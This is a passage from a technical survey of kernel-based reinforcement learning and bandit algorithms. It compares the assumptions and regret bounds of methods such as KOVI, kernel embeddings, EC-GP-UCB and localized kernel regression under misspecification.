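Other kernel methods avoid BiLin-UCB's search by making stronger assumptions. *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the least-squares algorithm of Jin and colleagues to kernels. The extended algorithm, KOVI, fits the values by kernel ridge regression and makes the exploration bonus proportional to the posterior standard deviation. Each fit has a closed form, so the running time is polynomial.

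The bonus takes the estimated values outside the kernel's function space. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that the Bellman operator maps every function with values between 0 and H, whether or not it lies in the RKHS, to a function of bounded RKHS norm. A sufficient condition is that the rewards, and the probability of each next state, are functions of norm at most 1. Over K episodes the regret is of order

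H²(γ_K + √(γ_K log N))√K,

where N is the number of functions needed to approximate every value estimate the algorithm might produce. This covering number is absent from the bandit bounds. It enters here because each regression target includes a value estimate fitted to the same data, so the confidence intervals must hold for all possible estimates at once. With d features, the bonus depends on a d × d matrix and log N is about d², which gives the factor d^1.5 in Jin and colleagues' bound.

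The covering number can make the bound useless for rough kernels. Vakili and Olkhovskaya (2023), in *Kernelized Reinforcement Learning with Order Optimal Regret Bounds*, point out that earlier bounds grow faster than the number of episodes for some Matérn kernels and for the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide neural networks. Their algorithm has sublinear regret in these cases, at the best possible rate for Matérn kernels. *Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats problems that continue indefinitely, without episodes, and also states its regret bounds in terms of information gain.

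Yang and colleagues also analyze two-layer neural networks. A network of finite width only approximates its kernel, and this adds a term to the regret. The term is proportional to the width to the power −1/12, so halving it takes 4,096 times as many neurons.

### Embedding the transitions

Chowdhury and Oliveira (2020), in *Value Function Approximations via Kernel Embeddings for No-Regret Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the covering number by learning the transitions instead of fitting each value function separately. They use one kernel for states and another for state-action pairs. The conditional mean embedding of a state-action pair is the state kernel's feature vector averaged over next states. Its inner product with a function V in the state kernel's space is the expected value E[V(s′)].

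The algorithm estimates all these vectors with one ridge regression. Its estimate of E[V(s′)] is a weighted sum of V at the next states observed so far, where the weights depend on how similar the earlier state-action pairs are to the current one. Since one confidence set for the embeddings covers every V of bounded norm, the regret over n steps is of order Hγ_n√n. For d linear features, this is √(Hd) times smaller than Jin and colleagues' bound, or about 32 times smaller for d = 100 and H = 10.

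Chowdhury and Oliveira attribute the improvement to their stronger assumptions. Every value estimate the algorithm can form, with its bonus, maximum over actions and cap at H, must lie in the state kernel's RKHS with bounded norm. This excludes the squared-exponential kernel in many continuous problems, because its RKHS contains only infinitely smooth functions and a value function usually has a kink where the best action changes or the cap takes effect.

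PC-PG, the policy-gradient method of Agarwal and colleagues, also has a guarantee for linear MDPs in an RKHS. In a linear MDP, every policy's Q-function is linear in the features, so the transfer error is zero. The number of samples and the running time are polynomial in the information gain and the effective horizon. Du and colleagues describe PC-PG's rate as worse than theirs. They object to KOVI's bound because its covering number depends on the algorithm and not only on the problem.

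### Which assumptions a richer kernel makes easier

The methods differ most in what they require of the kernel's function space.

| Method | What the function space must contain | What the bound depends on |
|---|---|---|
| BiLin-UCB, linear Q* and V* | Q* and V* | critical information gain |
| BiLin-UCB, Bellman complete | Q* and the backup of every function in the class | critical information gain |
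| KOVI | the backup of every bounded function | information gain, covering number |
| Kernel embeddings | every value estimate the algorithm can form, and the expected next value of every function in the state kernel's space | information gain |
| PC-PG | rewards and transition probabilities | information gain |

Adding a second kernel to the first makes the function space richer. Every function in the original space stays in the new one, and its norm doesn't increase. If the assumptions for KOVI, PC-PG or linear Q* and V* held before, they still hold, and they may now hold in problems where they didn't before. However, the information gain is larger and, for KOVI, the covering number may be too. In these cases the 2021 suggestion is reasonable, because a richer kernel can remove the misspecification and the bound gives the number of extra samples needed.

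Adding functions to a class can break Bellman completeness. In the embedding method, enlarging one space can likewise break a condition on the other. A richer state kernel makes it easier to include the value estimates, but the state-action kernel must then express the expected next values of more functions. A richer state-action kernel makes those expected values easier to express, but it also produces more value estimates for the state kernel to include.

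## When the kernel is also wrong: does information gain remove the amplification?

The kernel guarantees so far assume that the kernel's function space contains the true function. Bogunovic and Krause (2021) drop this assumption for bandits in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*. They assume only that some function with RKHS norm at most B is within ε of the true reward function at every input.

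The size of ε depends on B. Suppose the reward rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, and the kernel is squared-exponential with length scale 1. A function with norm B can change by at most about 0.01B over that distance. To stay within 0.25 of the reward, it must change by at least 0.5, so B must be at least 50. For ε = 0.05, B must be at least 90. A learner with a fixed kernel can therefore lower ε only by allowing larger norms, which increases the rest of the regret bound.

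### Wider confidence intervals

Bogunovic and Krause's first algorithm, EC-GP-UCB, is GP-UCB with enlarged confidence intervals. After t observations, with ridge penalty λ, it adds

ε√(t/λ) × σ_t(x)

to the usual interval at input x, where σ_t(x) is the posterior standard deviation. To see why this is enough, let m be the list of deviations between the true rewards and the best function in the class at the t inputs tried so far. The estimate is linear in the observations, so these deviations shift it by k_t(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shift is at most σ_t(x)/√λ times the length of m. That length is at most ε√t, because no entry exceeds ε in size.

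The standard deviations at the chosen inputs add up to at most √((2λ+1)γ_n n) over n rounds. Multiplying this by ε√(n/λ) gives the cost of misspecification, and the total regret is of order

B√(γ_n n) + γ_n√n + √γ_n·nε.

The factor √γ_n corresponds to √d in the linear bounds. For d linear features, γ_n is about d log n, so the last term becomes √d·nε up to a logarithmic factor, as in Lattimore and colleagues' bound. Linear bandits are a special case of kernel bandits, so no algorithm can guarantee a much smaller factor for every kernel.

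But √γ_n grows with the number of rounds, unlike √d. The table compares the factors for one input coordinate, ignoring constants and, for the linear features, the logarithm.

| Rounds n | 100 linear features | Squared exponential | Matérn, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 10^9 | 10 | 12 | 32 |
| 10^12 | 10 | 15 | 100 |

For ε = 0.01, the misspecification term for the Matérn kernel rises from 0.1 per round after a million rounds to 1 after 10^12, while the rest of the bound falls from about 0.1 to 0.01. The guarantee is therefore tightest at around a million rounds and loosens with more data.

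Raising the ridge penalty, as Whitehouse and colleagues did for GP-UCB, stops this growth. The proof works for any λ, and the bias from a larger one adds a term of order B√(λγ_n n) to the regret. With λ = n(ε/B)², the bias and the misspecification term are equal. For a Matérn kernel with p input coordinates, each then comes to

ε × (B/ε)^(p/(2ν+p))

per round, however large n is. With B = 1, ε = 0.01, ν = 1 and p = 1, this is 0.046, so the amplification factor settles at 4.6. But the loss is now proportional to ε^(2/3), and halving ε lowers it by only 37%.

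Some loss of order ε per round is unavoidable. Suppose the reward is zero everywhere except at one unknown input, where it is ε. The zero function has norm zero and is within ε of the truth. An agent that chooses among infinitely many inputs will almost surely never find that input, so it loses ε in every round.

### When ε is unknown

EC-GP-UCB needs to know ε. If its intervals are too narrow, the best input may look unpromising, so the agent may never try it and never reduce its uncertainty there. Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm avoids this by exploring evenly. It works in phases, like Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm for noisy rewards, but instead of computing a design it repeatedly measures the most uncertain of the remaining inputs. After m measurements, no remaining input has a standard deviation above √((1+2λ)γ_m/m). Multiplying this by ε√(m/λ) cancels m, and misspecification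 shifts every estimate by at most

ε√((2 + 1/λ)γ_m).

At the end of the phase, the algorithm eliminates inputs using the intervals for ε = 0. It may drop the best input, but it always keeps one that is worse by at most twice this shift. There are only about log n phases, so the regret matches that of EC-GP-UCB up to logarithmic factors. This method requires a fixed set of actions. When the available actions change at random from round to round, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of EC-GP-UCB with different guesses for ε, and discard those whose rewards fall below what their guarantees imply.

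### Regression weights that stay close to home

The upper bound of √γ_n·nε is far above the unavoidable nε. In May 2026, Maran and Szepesvári showed that for many kernels the misspecification term is close to nε.

They first consider a fixed dataset whose inputs come from one distribution. Let μᵢ and φᵢ be the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions under that distribution, and let the ridge penalty be nτ. With unlimited data, kernel ridge regression multiplies the target's coefficient on φᵢ by hᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + τ). The prediction at x is then a weighted average of the target over all inputs z, with weights

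w_x(z) = Σ hᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(z).

Some weights may be negative. The Lebesgue constant Λ of kernel ridge regression is the maximum over x of the mean absolute weight. Misspecification adds at most about (Λ + 1)ε to the error of any prediction, as with least squares in *Beyond Least Squares*.

If no eigenfunction exceeds 1 in absolute value, the mean squared weight is at most the effective dimension, d_eff = Σhᵢ, so the mean absolute weight is at most √d_eff, the same square root as before. This bound is nearly exact when the weights have mixed signs and are spread evenly over all inputs. It is far too large when most of the weight is on inputs close to x, because deviations elsewhere hardly matter.

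Fourier features concentrate the weight in this way. If hᵢ is 1 for the D lowest frequencies and 0 for the rest, the weights form a tall peak at x with ripples that fade with distance, and their mean absolute value grows only as log D. If hᵢ decreases gradually, the weights are a mixture of those for such cutoffs, with share hᵢ − hᵢ₊₁ for the cutoff at i. These shares add up to at most 1, so Λ is still at most of order log(1/τ). If hᵢ goes up and down many times, the bound depends on the sum of the absolute changes, which can be large.

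For products of p such one-dimensional kernels, Maran and Szepesvári's bound is of order log^(2p−1)(1/τ). This grows more slowly than any power of 1/τ, but it can be large in practice. If the one-dimensional eigenvalues fall as 1/i² and τ is 10^−6, then, ignoring constants, the bound is about 14 for p = 1, compared with about 40 for √d_eff. For p = 2, the bound is about 2,600, compared with about 110 for √d_eff, and it is smaller than √d_eff only when τ is below about 10^−16.

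The theorem for finite datasets allows any τ above zero, but it seems to require many more observations than the effective dimension. When there are as many random inputs as features and almost no penalty, the fit passes through every observation and can swing widely between them, even if Λ is small.

### Which kernels qualify

The logarithmic bound requires eigenfunctions that behave like Fourier features and eigenvalues that never increase with frequency. Periodic Matérn kernels with evenly spread data meet both conditions. The ordinary squared-exponential, Matérn, Wendland and spectral-mixture kernels do not automatically meet the first, because restricting them to a bounded domain changes their eigenfunctions. Wendland and spectral-mixture kernels also generally fail the second.

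As a substitute, Maran and Szepesvári suggest making a kernel periodic by adding shifted copies of it. If the period is much longer than the domain, the copies barely change the kernel there. But the eigenfunctions also depend on the data, and they are exactly Fourier features only if the data cover the whole period evenly. On the interval from −1 to 1, a period of 2 meets this condition but makes the two ends the same input. A longer period keeps the ends distinct, but the learner must be able to collect data outside the interval.

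Eigenvalues that go up and down are easier to repair if they stay below a constant times i^(−s) for some s > 0. The learner can replace each eigenvalue with the largest one at the same or any higher frequency. This makes the sequence non-increasing, keeps it below the same bound and doesn't increase the norm of any function.

Limiting the effective dimension does not by itself remove the amplification. Maran and Szepesvári construct a kernel whose nonzero eigenvalues lie only at or next to frequencies that are powers of two, with about half of them removed at random. Its weights spread over the whole domain, and Λ reaches order √d_eff for arbitrarily small τ. Smoothing this spectrum would mean filling its gaps, and the gap between 2^30 and 2^31 alone would add about a billion features.

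### Splitting the domain

A bandit algorithm chooses its own inputs and concentrates on promising ones, so an analysis that assumes a fixed input distribution doesn't apply. Maran and Szepesvári modify a 2020 algorithm by David Janz, David Burt and Javier González that divides the domain into cubes and fits a separate kernel regression in each. For a Matérn kernel, the algorithm splits a cube with side w into 2^p smaller cubes once it contains w^(−2ν) observations. With ν = 2.5, a cube with side 1/4 splits at 1,024 observations. The confidence intervals in a cube include the term ε√(N/λ), where N is the number of observations in that cube alone.

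Within a small cube, a function in the RKHS varies little, so N observations there have an information gain of only about (Nw^(2ν))^(p/(2ν+p)), up to logarithms. The splitting rule keeps Nw^(2ν) at or below 1. The information gain in each cube is therefore at most logarithmic, and so is the amplification. The number of cubes is at most of order γ_n, and the total regret is of order

√(γ_n n) + nε,

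up to logarithms. This improves both terms of the 2021 bound.

The logarithms are large enough to matter. In the proof, nε has a factor of (log n)^1.5, which is 51 for a million rounds and 145 for 10^12. Both are larger than √γ_n for the Matérn kernel with ν = 1 and one coordinate. Ignoring other constants, the new term becomes smaller than the old one only after about 10^13 rounds. The improvement comes sooner for rougher kernels with more coordinates. With ν = 1/2 and p = 5, √γ_n is about 320 after a million rounds, but the other term of the new bound has a factor of 3^p, which is 243 here.

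The result assumes that the kernel's eigenvalues shrink at a certain rate when the kernel is restricted to a smaller cube, and that the eigenfunctions on all these cubes share a common bound. Maran and Szepesvári cite earlier work to show that Matérn kernels satisfy both assumptions, but Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov know of no proof of the second. Their own grid argument appears to fill this gap. With D grid points in a cube of side w, the remaining variance at any input is of order w^(2ν)D^(−2ν/p). If there are at most w^(−2ν) observations, a constant number of grid points is enough to keep the information gain logarithmic.

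The hard examples behind ε√d violate the first assumption. Their actions have nearly perpendicular features, so they have no neighborhoods in which measuring one action helps predict the others.

Without localization, adding features may not help, because √d·ε need not vanish even when ε does. In an appendix, Maran and Szepesvári give the example of fitting polynomials of degree m to the reward 1 − √x on the interval from 0 to 1, and state that the error is of order 1/√m. This appears to be a mistake. Substituting x = t² turns the problem into approximating |t|, where the error is of order 1/m, so √m times the error does vanish. Moving the peak away from the edge repairs the example. For the reward 1 − √|x| on the interval from −1 to 1, the error is of order 1/√m, so √m times the error stays above a positive constant. An agent that divides the interval into small cells can still achieve vanishing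 regret per round on this problem.

### A correct kernel can still be too slow

Choosing a rougher kernel may remove the misspecification altogether, but learning can then take too long. *Perturbational Complexity by Distribution Mismatch* (Long and Han, 2022) studies problems with many steps in which the learner has a simulator and the reward function at each step has RKHS norm at most 1, so ε = 0.

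Their measure, the perturbational complexity by distribution mismatch, describes how much reward a learner can fail to detect. Suppose the learner draws n noisy observations from a distribution ν. It can't reliably distinguish a reward function from zero if the function's root mean square under ν is at most 1/√n. Yet some policy may mostly visit the region where that function is large. The measure, written Δ(1/√n), is the largest average reward that such a function can give any policy at a single step, with ν chosen to make this value as small as possible.

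When the learner knows the transition probabilities, Δ determines whether learning is feasible. Long and Han prove that in the worst case, any algorithm with n samples misjudges the value of the best policy by at least Δ(1/√n)/3 with probability at least 1/4. Fitting the rewards from n² samples per step and planning with the fitted rewards gives a loss of at most order HΔ(1/√n), up to logarithms. When the transitions are unknown, fitted Q-iteration has a similar bound with H³, but it requires that a Bellman backup increase the norm of any function in the RKHS by at most 1.

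If one distribution covers every policy well, Δ falls as 1/√n. If policies can concentrate on any state, the rate depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay. In Long and Han's example, an agent moves over a high-dimensional sphere. At each step it can move only a short distance forward or back along one coordinate, with the coordinates taken in a fixed order. The agent knows these rules exactly, and in a long episode it can get close to any point. The kernel is exp(−r), where r is the distance between two states.

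For this kernel, a function with norm 1 can have a peak 0.1 high and only about 0.01 wide. Such a peak could be in about 10^20 places on a sphere whose surface has p = 10 dimensions. With short enough steps and long enough episodes, the error is at least of order n^(−1/(2p)), so halving it takes about a million times as many samples. In supervised learning with the same kernel, the root mean squared error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, up to logarithmic factors, so 16 times as many samples are enough to halve it.

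### From one step to many

The misspecification bounds of Bogunovic and Krause and of Maran and Szepesvári apply only to single-step problems. In multi-step problems, if the class is only known to fit Q* to within ε, errors can compound as they do for linear features. Even with unlimited data, each step can multiply the error by Λ and add (1 + Λ)ε. For averages over groups of similar states, Λ = 1 and the bound after ten steps is 20ε. When Λ = 3, it is about 118,000ε. Reducing √d to a logarithm is therefore not enough unless another condition, such as a low inherent Bellman error, stops errors from multiplying.

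Most kernel analyses of problems with many steps assume ε = 0. Chowdhury and Gopalan require the rewards and the average transitions to lie in an RKHS, and *Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* requires the probability of each next state to be a function of norm at most 1. The two episodic bounds that Huang and colleagues compare assume completeness with respect to an RKHS. Flynn and colleagues note that γ_n usually grows linearly on unbounded state spaces. A misspecification term of √γ_n·nε would then be of order n^1.5·ε.

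*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* allows a positive ε over many steps and for general function classes. Its single-step theorem uses a regularization parameter of at least order nε², the same growth as λ = n(ε/B)² in the kernel bandit. One could apply its bounds to a kernel by covering the RKHS ball with finitely many functions and using information gain to bound the eluder dimension. But its single-step proof seems to omit a factor of the dimension from the misspecification term. With that factor restored, the misspecification term in a kernel version would probably contain the information gain.

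Localization may be a more promising way to remove the amplification. Maran and Szepesvári cite a 2024 paper on continuous MDPs by Davide Maran and co-authors, in which the factor √d disappears when the feature map is locally linear.
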